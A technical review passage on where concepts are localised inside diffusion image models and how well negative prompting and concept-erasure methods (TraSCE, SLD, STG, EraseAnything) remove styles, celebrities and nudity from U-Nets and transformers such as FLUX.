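3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite one layer's activations with the saved ones. If the style comes back, they call that layer causal.

The score for a layer is its average indirect effect,

$$\text{AIE} = \big|\,\text{CLIP}(x_{\text{restored}}, c) - \text{CLIP}(x_{\text{corrupted}}, c)\,\big|,$$

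the change in the CLIP score with caption $c$ when the layer is restored. To decide how large a score had to be, the team asked people to judge images from ten prompts per attribute. The attributes were objects, styles, colours and actions.

In CLIP's text encoder, the team found a single causal state for all four attributes, in the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token. Diff-QuickFix, the closed-form method from the same paper, therefore edits a matrix in that layer. Applying the same edit to any of the 11 later self-attention layers did not remove the concept, so tracing was useful for choosing where to edit.

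In the U-Net, by contrast, many layers were causal, especially in the second half of the network. Which layers were causal also depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer could restore a style but not an object, a colour or an action, and a cross-attention layer in the middle could restore only actions. Most other cross-attention layers were not causal, even though the prompt enters the U-Net only through cross-attention.

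A likely reason is that restoring a layer can bring back more than knowledge of Van Gogh. The saved activations come from a run in which the image was already taking on his style, and a self-attention or convolutional layer carries much of that image. Basu and colleagues found that restoring some layers could bring the image back close to the original even after they had added noise to the entire text embedding. In such cases, the restored layer may be supplying the image from the clean run, even if a different layer first produced the style from the painter's name.

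The pattern also differs between U-Net models. Basu and colleagues repeated the tracing on newer models in the 2024 paper that introduced LocoEdit. They still found the single causal state in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SDXL, which combines two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They concluded that this state appears only in models whose sole text encoder is a single CLIP encoder. If so, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 should not have one either, though the paper tested neither. Only about 5% of the layers in SDXL's U-Net were causal, far fewer than in the earlier Stable Diffusion models, and DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strong causal layers.

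### Replacing the prompt in a few layers

The 2024 paper also introduced LocoGen, a search that withholds the concept from some layers instead of restoring it in one. LocoGen gives a window of $m$ adjacent layers the vectors of a neutral prompt, such as "a house in the style of a painting", while the other layers receive those of "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the picture loses the style, the layers in the window control it.

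With $M$ cross-attention layers, there are $M - m + 1$ windows of $m$ consecutive layers. LocoGen generates images for each window and scores them with CLIP. For a style or an object, the best window is the one whose images have the lowest score against the original prompt. For a fact, such as who the British monarch is, the neutral prompt names a different person, and the best window is the one whose images have the highest score against that prompt. LocoGen looks for the smallest window that passes a set threshold.

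Very few layers were enough to control each kind of concept. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers starting at layer 8 control style, and two starting at layer 6 control objects and facts. Of SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers, three starting at layer 45 control style and five starting at layer 15 control objects. Five people compared 132 pairs of images made with and without the replacement and confirmed the expected change in 92.58% of cases. OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Midjourney images, had its control layers in the same places as Stable Diffusion 1.5, so fine-tuning had apparently not moved them.

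Basu and colleagues narrowed the search within those layers by ranking the 1,280 outputs of the key and value matrices by how much they differed between prompts with and without a painter's name. Switching off the top 50 to 100 removed the style, though image quality fell as the number grew.

DeepFloyd was again the exception. Its control layers vary by prompt, starting at layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the president of the United States.

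In Stable Diffusion 1.5, causal tracing finds knowledge spread through the U-Net and mostly outside cross-attention, while LocoGen finds that two cross-attention layers control it. Both can be right, because tracing tests whether one layer is enough to produce a concept, while LocoGen tests whether a group of layers is necessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the model's 16 cross-attention layers adds some of Van Gogh's style, and that the style becomes visible once the total reaches 7. Layers 8 and 9 add 3 each, and the other 14 add 0.25 each, for a total of 9.5. Giving the neutral prompt to layers 8 and 9 lowers the total to 3.5, and the style disappears. But restoring layer 8 alone in a corrupted run contributes only 3, so the style does not return and tracing does not count the layer as causal.

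### The blocks of three diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, took the prompt replacement to transformers, but chose the blocks in a cheaper way. They first measure how much the concept's tokens add to the image tokens in each block. For text token $j$ and image token $i$, the attention contribution is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_{h} A^{h}_{ij}\, v^{h}_j\, W^{h}_o \Big\rVert_2 ,$$

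where $h$ runs over the attention heads and $W_o^h$ is the matrix that turns a head's result into an update of the image token. A word therefore scores highly only if the image attends to it and its value vector is large enough to matter. The team averages this over image tokens, prompts and random seeds, ranks the blocks, and gives the top $K$ a neutral prompt to see whether the concept disappears.

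The method was applied to 1,108 artists' styles and 171 other concepts: celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and sensitive content. The models were PixArt-α, with 28 blocks, SANA, with 10 by the paper's count, and FLUX, with 57. Only FLUX is an MM-DiT. PixArt-α is a transformer that takes in T5's text vectors through cross-attention, so every block receives the same vectors, as in a U-Net.

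The models varied widely in how concentrated the important blocks were. In SANA, these blocks formed a narrow group. They were more scattered in PixArt-α, though a few recurred for most concepts. Concentration also varied by category of concept. In FLUX, replacing the prompt in only two blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score for copyrighted characters. LLaVA's recognition of characters, landmarks and celebrities fell much more than its recognition of animals, which suggests that more of the network contributes to drawing an animal.

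The number of blocks needed to remove a style varies even between painters. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough for about 80% of the artists, but Picasso's style typically took six to eight and Van Gogh's about twelve. Zarei and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for a pattern in lists of artists grouped by the number of blocks, and its output was that simple, abstract styles needed fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. This is an impression rather than a measurement, though the example images fit it.

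The ranking is a good but inexact shortcut. On PixArt-α, the team also tried every window of six adjacent blocks. The best window lowered the CLIP score by 0.0232, compared with 0.0194 for the six blocks with the highest attention contribution, so the ranking captured 84% of the effect with about one twenty-eighth of the computation. Some of the missing effect may come from processes that the formula leaves out, since it includes only what passes from text to image through attention. It excludes the feed-forward layers, where tracing studies of language models had located facts, and in FLUX it also excludes what text tokens pass to one another.

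The FLUX result is also hard to interpret because replacing the text vectors in one block may change what later blocks receive. The researchers run the model once with the concept and once with the neutral prompt, then copy the second run's text vectors into the chosen blocks of the first. In PixArt-α, the block after a chosen one receives the original prompt again. In FLUX, each block passes its text vectors to the next, and the paper describes no step that restores the originals. Without such a step, a swap in block 5 would leave every later block with text vectors that contain little information about the concept. If the two blocks for copyrighted characters include an early one, most of the network may never have received the character's name, and the result would show little about how many blocks are needed to draw the character.

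Zarei and colleagues also used the ranking to choose which blocks to train for erasure. They trained PixArt-α with Concept Ablation's loss to remove 30 artists' styles, changing either all the weights or only five of the 28 blocks. After 200 steps, both versions had removed the styles about equally well, but the five-block version did less damage to other styles and to image quality. Its training was also 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory. Removing a style therefore doesn't require changing most of a transformer's blocks, at least in a model with cross-attention. The experiment didn't test whether five other blocks would have worked as well, since it compared the chosen five only with training every block.

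### Middle blocks in one model, first blocks in another

Li and colleagues locate concepts in the middle blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5. They added random noise to the output of one block at a time in the Medium model, which has 24 blocks. Noise in an early block made the image unrecognisable, and noise in a late block changed only fine details. Noise in a middle block changed the main content, such as Taylor Swift's face or the swirls of a Van Gogh sky. The attention maps for the words "Taylor Swift" also concentrated on her face only in the middle blocks.

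The evidence consists of example images and attention maps, and the noise test is biased towards the middle blocks. Noise added in block 2 passes through 22 more blocks and ruins the whole image, including the concept, whether or not block 2 is involved in representing Taylor Swift. Noise added in block 23 has almost no later blocks to affect. Somewhere in between, the noise will change a face while still leaving a recognisable picture. The attention maps are better evidence because they do not depend on accumulated damage.

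In Li and colleagues' own erasure experiments, steering a single early block worked better than steering only middle blocks. Their method adds a steering vector, a fixed direction from the unwanted concept to a harmless one, to the text tokens. A celebrity detector scored unedited images at 0.602. Steering one middle block left the score at 0.625, and steering several middle blocks lowered it only to 0.547. Steering a single early block lowered it to 0.395, and steering blocks 3 to 10 together lowered it to 0.020. The concept may be easiest to read in the middle blocks, but the early blocks have already begun to form the person's image by then.

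Kumar and colleagues found different locations in different MM-DiTs. They had to adapt LocoEdit because its search assumes that all layers receive the same text vectors. Using 100 random captions of everyday scenes, they set the key and value projections to zero in three consecutive layers at a time and measured how far the CLIP score fell. The layers that mattered most were 18, 19 and 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, about halfway through its 38 blocks, and 1, 2 and 3 in FLUX.

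This test measures how much the whole picture depends on the prompt at each depth. The captions contained no particular target concept, so a layer that handles the layout of a kitchen counts as much as one that handles a face. The agreement with Li and colleagues about the middle of Stable Diffusion 3.5 is not a replication, since the models have different sizes and the tests measure different things. Kumar and colleagues used the result only to choose which layers to edit, and did not explain why FLUX differs. The early layers of FLUX may pass most of the prompt's content to the image tokens, leaving later layers less to take from the text.

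None of these experiments directly locates stored knowledge, because a layer can influence an image without storing anything about the concept. Scrambling the text encoder's output would remove Van Gogh's style from every image, but the information needed to paint his swirls could still all be in the denoising network. A layer may store such information, pass on the result of an earlier layer, or come before the rest of the network. Ablating the layer or adding noise to it can change the image in all three cases.

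Prompt-based searches also miss content that the prompt doesn't mention. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, studied such content in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated images from open prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used a classifier to label each one, for example as a man or a woman. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict that label from each layer's activations. Probes on self-attention layers were generally more accurate than probes on cross-attention layers, and accuracy peaked near the middle of the U-Net.

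A probe shows only that information is present in a layer, but the team also intervened there. Steering two to four self-attention layers reduced the gap between the model's gender distribution and the intended one from 0.564 to 0.087, and the images matched the prompt almost as well as before. The role of self-attention may also explain why ESD-u suits nudity better than ESD-x. ESD-u trains the weights outside cross-attention, which a search that swaps prompts could not have found.

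### Whether transformers spread concepts more widely

Prompt replacement is the closest to a common scale for comparing U-Nets with multimodal diffusion transformers, because LocoGen and the method of Zarei and colleagues both use it. The percentages are the share of text-receiving layers or blocks that had to receive the neutral prompt.

| Model | Design | Layers or blocks replaced | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
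| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | U-Net | 2 of 16 (13%) | Style removed |
| SDXL | U-Net | 3 of 70 (4%) | Style removed |
| SDXL | U-Net | 5 of 70 (7%) | Object removed |
| PixArt-α | Transformer with cross-attention | 4 of 28 (14%) | Styles of about 80% of artists removed |
| PixArt-α | Transformer with cross-attention | About 12 of 28 (43%) | Van Gogh's style removed |
| FLUX | MM-DiT | 2 of 57 (4%) | CLIP score for copyrighted characters noticeably lower |

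These figures do not show that transformers spread concepts over more of the network than U-Nets do. Van Gogh's style is the only concept measured in both designs, and it appears more diffuse in the transformer, at 43% of blocks against 13%. But LocoGen used a threshold on the CLIP score, whereas Zarei and colleagues counted a style as removed only when the image was about as far from that style as one generated without the painter's name in the prompt. PixArt-α also uses cross-attention, as U-Nets do, so joint attention cannot explain why Van Gogh's style is spread over its blocks.

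The best evidence that concepts are spread across many layers of an MM-DiT comes from Kumar and colleagues' editing experiments. LocoEdit changed only the three layers they had located, while UCE changed every layer. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, unlearning accuracy for objects was 37.9% with LocoEdit and 84.5% with UCE. On FLUX it was 35.8% and 87.5%. Unedited models would score about 5% on this measure, so editing three layers produced only part of the effect. But in U-Nets, Basu and colleagues had found that editing the located layers worked better than editing all layers.

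That contrast suggests that transformers may spread some concepts more widely, but the published experiments do not establish it. Kumar and colleagues chose their three layers for their influence on everyday captions, while Basu and colleagues chose theirs separately for styles, objects and facts. A poor choice of layers would produce the same result as a widely spread concept. LocoEdit was also weaker in newer U-Nets, lowering the CLIP score for erased styles less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL than in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The differences within each design are at least as large as those between the two designs.

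The claim that concepts lie far from the text input has even less support as a general rule. In FLUX, the most influential layers are the first three. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large they are halfway through, but so are the layers that control style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is a U-Net. Edits at the input can also affect concepts stored in deeper layers, as TEA's retrained text encoders showed on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

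## Negative prompts and concepts with many wordings

Li and colleagues partly blame the failure of negative prompts on the broad semantic space of MM-DiTs, but they do not measure that space.

### What a broader space would mean in practice

One way to test the idea is to count how many descriptions lead a model to the same target. A tester could replace "Elon Musk" with "the founder of SpaceX at a rocket launch", or "Van Gogh" with "a night sky in thick, swirling strokes of blue and yellow". A classifier then measures how often the target is recognized, with rate $r_{\text{name}}$ for prompts that include the name and $r_{\text{desc}}$ for prompts with only a description. The ratio $r_{\text{desc}}/r_{\text{name}}$ shows how easily indirect wording produces the concept. Dividing by $r_{\text{name}}$ matters because some models draw Elon Musk badly even when the prompt names him.

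If the claim is right, this ratio should be higher in MM-DiTs than in U-Nets for the same list of descriptions. A negative prompt with the person's name should also lower $r_{\text{name}}$ much more than $r_{\text{desc}}$. The images could vary too. A caricature and a childhood portrait can show the same person, and a keyword might suppress only the usual portrait.

U-Nets also respond to indirect wording. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) found that Stable Diffusion could produce inappropriate images from prompts that did not mention such content. After Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style from a U-Net, the title of one of his paintings still produced that painting. It is still an open question whether transformers do this more than U-Nets.

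### What a negative prompt subtracts

Write $v_p$, $v_n$ and $v_\varnothing$ for the network's predictions with the prompt, the negative prompt and the empty prompt. With negative prompting, the guidance formula becomes

$$\hat v = v_n + w\,(v_p - v_n).$$

The sampler compares the predictions that the two prompts lead to, not their words. A keyword in the negative prompt can therefore work against a synonym in the main prompt if the model would draw much the same thing for both.

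A simplified calculation shows what the keyword removes. Let $d = v_n - v_\varnothing$ be the direction of the unwanted concept, and suppose that the prompt's own direction is $v_p - v_\varnothing = a\,d + r$. Here $a$ measures how strongly the prompt calls for the concept, compared with the negative prompt, and $r$ is everything else in the prompt. Substituting gives

$$\hat v = v_\varnothing + \big[1 + w(a-1)\big]\,d + w\,r.$$

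Without the negative prompt, the concept's strength would be $wa$. At $w = 5$, the negative prompt lowers the strength from 2.5 to $-1.5$ for a prompt that only half suggests the concept ($a = 0.5$), so the sampler moves away from the concept. For a prompt that names the concept outright ($a = 1$), the strength drops from 5 to 1, so a weak version remains.

The keyword has no effect on $r$, and the formula amplifies all of $r$. If the model's prediction for "Van Gogh" consists mainly of swirling night skies, much of his style will end up in $r$ when a prompt requests a portrait in short parallel strokes. In this sense, a keyword covers only part of a concept, whatever the architecture.

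*Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) identifies a different problem, which it calls guidance collapse. The distance between $\hat v$ and $v_n$ is $w\lVert v_p - v_n\rVert$, so when $v_p$ and $v_n$ coincide, the sampler follows the prediction for the unwanted concept. Adversarial prompts exploit this, but a plain request for the concept can also cause it.

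In one test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt was "Image of a golf ball" and the negative prompt named the same object. A classifier still recognised a golf ball in 45.6% of images. Across ten object classes, recognition of the targeted class fell from 78.2% to 19.4%, but recognition of the classes meant to be kept also fell, from 78.2% to 56.9%. Missing synonyms cannot explain these failures, because the keyword matched the prompt exactly.

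### Three other methods that leave the weights unchanged

Jain and colleagues' method, TraSCE, starts from the empty prompt instead of the negative one:

$$\hat v = v_\varnothing + w\,(v_p - v_n).$$

The concept's strength is now $w(a-1)$, which is zero when the prompt names it outright. A second step shifts the noisy image itself,

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \lambda\,\nabla_{x_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert v_p - v_n\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

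to bring the two predictions closer together. This looks like the wrong direction, but with the new formula it makes the sampler fall back on the empty prompt. The exponential is close to zero when the predictions differ a lot, so the step should barely affect unrelated prompts.

TraSCE lowered average recognition of the ten objects to 0.06%, but recognition of the other classes was still only 55.8%. The new formula therefore fixed the incomplete removal but not the side effects. In an example on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the negative prompt "swimsuit" suppressed a bikini, and "bikini" suppressed a swimsuit. These are single images, but they show the method does not need an exact keyword.

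Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) also combines three predictions:

$$\hat v = v_\varnothing + w\,\big[v_p - v_\varnothing - \mu\,(v_n - v_\varnothing)\big].$$

The weight $\mu$ has a separate value for each entry of the latent grid. It falls to zero where the prompt already steers the image far enough from the unwanted concept, so harmless images change less. If $\mu$ were 1 everywhere, the formula would reduce to TraSCE's. SLD also leaves the first sampling steps unchanged to preserve the layout.

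All three methods remove most nudity from the U-Net's images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity for 17.8% of the I2P prompts. The rate fell to 0.74% with negative prompting, to between 1.74% and 3.95% with three settings of SLD, and to 0.45% with TraSCE.

Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG), from Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, judges the emerging picture instead of relying on a negative prompt. During sampling it estimates the finished image, which for rectified flow is $\hat x_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$. A function $h$ scores how safe that image is, and the method changes the text vectors $c$ to raise the score:

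$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, h(\hat x_1).$$

For nudity, $h$ comes from NudeNet's confidence scores. For an artist, $h$ compares the image's CLIP similarity to "art" with its similarity to the artist's name. A threshold determines which steps include the update. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, recognition of Van Gogh's style fell from 100% to 30%, while recognition of other artists' styles fell only from 89% to 85%. However, computing the gradient raised memory use from 8.2 to 45.4 GB at full precision.

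### The same methods on two transformers

Li and colleagues tested these methods on two MM-DiTs, except for TraSCE, which they ran only on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They used 100 prompts per concept, written by GPT-4o. The celebrity columns show the score from GIPHY's face detector, averaged over five celebrities, and the nudity columns show the score from NudeNet.

| | Celebrity, SD 3.5 Medium | Celebrity, FLUX.1 dev | Nudity, SD 3.5 Medium | Nudity, FLUX.1 dev |
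|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.602 | 0.613 | 0.739 | 0.359 |
| Negative prompting | 0.034 | 0.532 | 0.296 | 0.364 |
| SLD | 0.029 | 0.433 | 0.526 | 0.268 |
| STG | 0.046 | 0.396 | 0.490 | 0.248 |
| TraSCE | 0.061 | | 0.460 | |

Negative prompting reduced celebrity detection by 94% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by 13% on FLUX.1 dev. The LLaVA results were similar, falling from 0.524 to 0.022 on the first model and from 0.602 to 0.482 on the second. Negative prompting reduced nudity by 60% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium but did not reduce it on FLUX.1 dev.

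FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium both use joint attention, T5-XXL and rectified flow, so those features alone cannot explain why negative prompting failed on FLUX.1 dev. The celebrity result on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also contradicts the general claim that the prompt hardly affects concepts in an MM-DiT. A weaker version of the claim could still be true, because FLUX.1 dev has almost five times as many parameters and a larger model may connect a concept with more descriptions. But that would be an effect of size, not of the MM-DiT design.

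The gap between the models also depends on the method and the concept. SLD reduced the nudity score by 29% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 25% on FLUX.1 dev, while STG reduced it by 34% and 31%, respectively. With these two methods, only celebrities were much harder to remove from FLUX.1 dev than from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

Missing keywords don't easily explain STG's weak result on celebrities, because STG responds to what appears in the picture, regardless of the prompt's wording. Its settings may matter more. In Na and colleagues' own test on FLUX, which used violent content, 11% of images were safe without protection and 28% to 70% were safe with STG, depending on the threshold.

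### Guidance distillation

Guidance distillation, which sets FLUX.1 dev apart from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, may explain more of the difference. The distilled network, or student, receives the guidance strength $g$ as an additional input and learns to approximate the guided prediction of an ordinary model, its teacher:

$$\tilde v_p = v_\varnothing + g\,(v_p - v_\varnothing).$$

With a negative prompt, the sampler applies a second guidance strength $w$ to two of these predictions:

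$$\hat v = \tilde v_n + w\,(\tilde v_p - \tilde v_n) = v_\varnothing + g\,\big[1 + w(a-1)\big]\,d + g\,w\,r.$$

If the prompt names the concept, so that $a = 1$, the concept has strength $g$ with or without the negative prompt. In an ordinary model, the same negative prompt reduces the strength from $w$ to 1. If the student copies its teacher accurately, a negative prompt should therefore have little effect on a named celebrity in FLUX.1 dev but a large effect in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, as Li and colleagues found.

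The calculation also predicts that negative prompts can still work on FLUX.1 dev when the prompt only suggests the concept. In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 prompts that imply an object or attribute without naming it. For example, "A bathroom" usually produces a bathtub. They used a vision-language model to check whether the implied concept was absent from each image and to rate image quality from 1 to 5.

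| | Concept absent, FLUX.1 dev | Image quality | Concept absent, FLUX.1 schnell | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 14.38% | 4.73 | 24.50% | 4.48 |
| "Without" added to the prompt | 3.88% | 4.77 | 4.12% | 4.51 |
| Negative prompting | 71.12% | 3.91 | 31.38% | 2.46 |
| Ko and colleagues' method | 86.88% | 4.63 | 85.25% | 4.39 |

Negative prompting on FLUX.1 dev removed most of the implied concepts but reduced quality. The time per image rose from 25.6 to 50.4 seconds, which is consistent with running a second pass at each step. The loss of quality is consistent with the formula, which multiplies the rest of the prompt by $gw$. Ko and colleagues set $w$ to 3.5. If $g$ was also 3.5, the multiplier was about 12, far above the usual range.

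FLUX.1 schnell, a version that needs only four sampling steps, shows how much the method of subtraction matters. Ordinary negative prompting barely worked there and ruined many images. Ko and colleagues attribute such failures to predictions that differ too much between the two prompts, especially when there are few steps. Their own method subtracts the negative prompt inside the attention layers instead. Let $Z^+$ be what an image token receives from the text under the prompt, and $Z^-$ what it would receive under the negative prompt. The method replaces $Z^+$ with

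$$Z^+ - \alpha\,\big[Z^- - \mathrm{proj}_{Z^+}(Z^-)\big],$$

so it removes only the part of $Z^-$ that is perpendicular to the prompt's own contribution. With the same model and the same keywords, the concept was now absent from 85% of images, so the keywords had not been too narrow.

This result does not carry over directly to concept erasure. If the prompt asks for the unwanted concept, $Z^-$ points largely in the same direction as $Z^+$, so the formula removes little. Ko and colleagues designed it to protect what the user asked for, but an erasure method has to override that request.

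TraSCE provides better evidence on erasure. On the I2P prompts, it reduced NudeNet detections for FLUX.1 dev from 605 to 10. The CLIP score on everyday captions hardly changed (30.87 to 30.91), and the FID rose from 20.41 to 21.41. TraSCE leaves the weights unchanged and specifies the concept with a negative prompt, so it is one of the methods that Li and colleagues expect to fail on an MM-DiT. Its formula also avoids the problem with distillation. The student's prediction for the empty prompt is just $v_\varnothing$, so the concept's strength is $gw(a-1)$, which is again zero when the prompt names the concept outright.

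Guidance distillation does not explain every result. Li and colleagues also ran negative prompting on I2P with FLUX.1 dev, and the NudeNet score rose from 0.148 to 0.160. The formula predicts a clear reduction, since many of these prompts only imply nudity. A value of $w$ close to 1 could explain the discrepancy, because the negative prompt drops out of the formula at $w = 1$, but Li and colleagues do not report which guidance strengths they used for the baselines on FLUX.1 dev.

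The style results suggest that the negative prompt was not switched off completely. The Gram score, which compares an image's textures with those of the unedited version and starts at 1, fell to 0.217 on FLUX.1 dev and 0.180 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The score responds to any change in texture, so the drop shows that the images changed but not that the style disappeared.

Repeating the celebrity test on FLUX.1 dev with $g = 1$ and a higher $w$ would settle much of this. At $g = 1$, the student should behave like an ordinary model if its training covered that value. If negative prompting still failed, distillation could not be the main cause.

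### Do newer models respond to more indirect wordings?

Ko and colleagues came close to testing the claim with their 200 prompts, but they tested only MM-DiTs. They also selected the prompts using FLUX.1 dev, keeping a prompt-concept pair only if the concept appeared in at least two of four images. More than 75% of the pairs met the same condition in FLUX.1 schnell and in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. A lower figure for a U-Net would be hard to interpret, because any model not used to select the prompts is likely to score lower. A fair comparison would select one set of prompts with an MM-DiT and another with a U-Net, then run both sets on both models.

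If anything, the I2P results for unedited models are evidence against the claim. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity about four times as often as FLUX.1 dev. If FLUX.1 dev connected nudity with more wordings, one would expect the opposite. But FLUX.1 dev may have been trained on fewer explicit images, and the comparison does not correct for how readily each model produces nudity when a prompt asks for it directly.

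Na and colleagues compared the two designs more directly, using STG and a set of adversarial prompts for violence. GPT-4o classified the images as safe or unsafe, and image similarity measured how close the protected images were to the originals.

| | Safe images without STG | Safe images with STG | Image similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL (U-Net) | 4% | 77% | 0.80 |
| FLUX (MM-DiT) | 11% | 70% | 0.60 |
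| Stable Diffusion 3 (MM-DiT) | 12% | 68% | 0.57 |

At STG's strongest setting, the U-Net's share of safe images was 7 to 9 percentage points higher than the transformers', and its images changed less. This is some evidence that violent content is harder to suppress in an MM-DiT. It does not show that more wordings produce violent images in the transformers, because all three models received the same prompts and STG does not depend on the wording. The difference is also small compared with the gap between the two MM-DiTs in Li and colleagues' celebrity test, where their scores after negative prompting were 0.034 and 0.532.

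## Fine-tuning and closed-form methods for transformer models

Guidance distillation weakens negative prompts on FLUX.1 dev, but it does not prevent anyone from changing the weights. ESD, the oldest of the fine-tuning methods, needs only the network's predictions with and without the target phrase. It carries over to rectified flow once velocities replace noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \Big(v_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[v_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,c) - v_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]\Big)\Big\rVert^2 .$$

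On a straight path, the estimated noise is $x_t - t\,v$. Substituting this into the original loss cancels $x_t$ and leaves the velocity loss multiplied by $t^2$. The two losses therefore have the same target at every step, but the velocity loss gives relatively more weight to the early, noisy steps that determine the image's layout.

In FLUX.1 dev, the term in square brackets is already multiplied by the guidance strength $g$, because the distilled network predicts the guided velocity directly. Fan and colleagues use $\eta = 2$, so if training runs at $g = 3.5$, the training target includes the concept's direction multiplied by −7. ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 reaches about the same strength after the sampler applies its usual guidance of 7.5.

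The methods for transformers differ mainly in which weights they train and how they protect other content, since the loss does not specify either.

### EraseAnything and EraseAnything++

Gao, Lu and colleagues present EraseAnything (ICML 2025) as the first erasure method developed specifically for flow-based generators. They formulate erasure as a bi-level problem, with one optimisation nested inside another. Fan and colleagues' EraseAnything++ (2026) keeps the main losses but balances them with the constrained update that Z-Erase also uses.

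Both versions train a LoRA on the text queries and keys in FLUX's dual-stream blocks. The LoRA for one concept has fewer than 1.2 million parameters, less than 0.01% of the model's size. The text value projections do not change, so training can reduce the attention a word receives but can only indirectly control what the word contributes. This may limit the method, because Zhou and colleagues found that text values matter more than keys in FLUX.

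The erasure objective adds an attention penalty to ESD's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_e = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}} + \gamma_1 \sum_{n \in N} \sum_i A_{in}, \qquad \gamma_1 = 0.01,$$

where $N$ is the set of positions that the target's tokens occupy in the prompt. The positions in $N$ keep changing, because the words of the prompt appear in random order during training.

One preservation loss keeps the velocity predictions for other concepts close to those of the original model. When the target is "nude" in "a nude girl", for example, the model should still be able to draw a girl. This loss protects only the concepts in the training prompts, so the team added a second one, the reverse self-contrastive loss. It compares attention maps from an early sampling step. Let $F^e$ be the feature for the target word, $F^{syn}$ the feature for a synonym such as "naked", and $F^1$ to $F^K$ the features for $K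 = 3$ unrelated concepts. To obtain them, the method puts each word into the same prompt and starts from the same noise. The published formula is

$$\mathcal{L}_{rsc} = \log \frac{\sum_i \exp(F^e \cdot F^i/\tau)}{\exp(F^e \cdot F^{syn}/\tau)} .$$

Fan and colleagues aim to move the target's feature $F^e$ towards the unrelated concepts and away from the synonym's feature $F^{syn}$, so that the word loses its link to the picture. Minimising the formula as printed does the opposite, because the loss falls when $F^e$ and $F^{syn}$ become more alike. Inverting the fraction gives the intended effect, and the ablations fit that version better. The temperature $\tau = 0.07$ makes the loss selective, because a difference of 0.1 in similarity changes a term's weight by a factor of about 4, compared with 1.1 at $\tau = 1$.

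The unrelated concepts come from GPT-4o rather than from T5 similarity. Each variant in the table changes one part of this selection and then erases nudity from FLUX.1 dev.

| Source of the concepts | NudeNet detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plus synonyms | 182 | 21.67 | 30.35 |
| Random nouns, plus synonyms | 186 | 22.68 | 29.81 |
| Synonyms only | 181 | 23.08 | 29.54 |
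| GPT-4o only | 251 | 21.72 | 30.30 |

The synonyms help erase the concept, and the unrelated concepts protect everything else if they are plausible substitutes in the prompt. An open language model with 1.5 billion parameters did almost as well as GPT-4o, with 190 detections and an FID of 22.26. None of the variants selected concepts by T5 similarity, so the experiment does not show that this method would select poor concepts.

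### What EraseAnything++ gains from its parts

The unedited FLUX.1 dev produced 605 NudeNet detections on the I2P prompts. EraseAnything reduced this to 199 and EraseAnything++ to 182. FID rose only slightly, from 21.32 to 21.75 with EraseAnything and 21.67 with EraseAnything++. Armpits, bellies and feet account for 124 of the 182 detections that remain with EraseAnything++. In a test with 100 artists to erase and 100 to keep, the gap between the CLIP scores for retained and erased styles was 6.18 with EraseAnything and 6.61 with EraseAnything++. The new optimisation in EraseAnything++ therefore brings a modest gain on both tasks.

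EraseAnything did less well when another team ran it. *FlowErase-RL* reports that EraseAnything reduced nudity detections on FLUX.1 schnell by 40%, compared with 67% in Fan and colleagues' test on FLUX.1 dev. The paper also reports that recognition fell to 79% of the original rate for erased objects and to 72% for other objects. Settings that suit one version of FLUX may not suit the other.

Fan and colleagues also tested the losses separately, on 50 celebrities to erase and 50 to keep. The figures are CLIP scores, where lower is better in the first column and higher is better in the second.

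| Losses | Erased celebrities | Retained celebrities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, attention penalty | 19.2 | 23.5 | 4.3 |
| ESD, velocity preservation | 26.8 | 28.8 | 2.0 |
| ESD, contrastive | 21.5 | 27.1 | 5.6 |
| Attention penalty, velocity preservation, contrastive | 21.8 | 27.9 | 6.1 |
| All four | 20.1 | 28.2 | 8.1 |

Three of the losses reach 6.1 without ESD, so the attention maps alone provide much of the training signal. Adding ESD's loss improves both columns slightly.

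On the same celebrities, the constrained update reached a difference of 8.1. Adding the losses with a fixed weight on preservation gave 4.0 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.3 at a weight of 10. PCGrad and MGDA, two general methods for conflicting objectives, reached 4.4 and 2.9. Both look for updates that serve the two objectives equally, which limited erasure. The two fixed weights differ by a factor of 100, however, so a weight between them might have come closer to 8.1.

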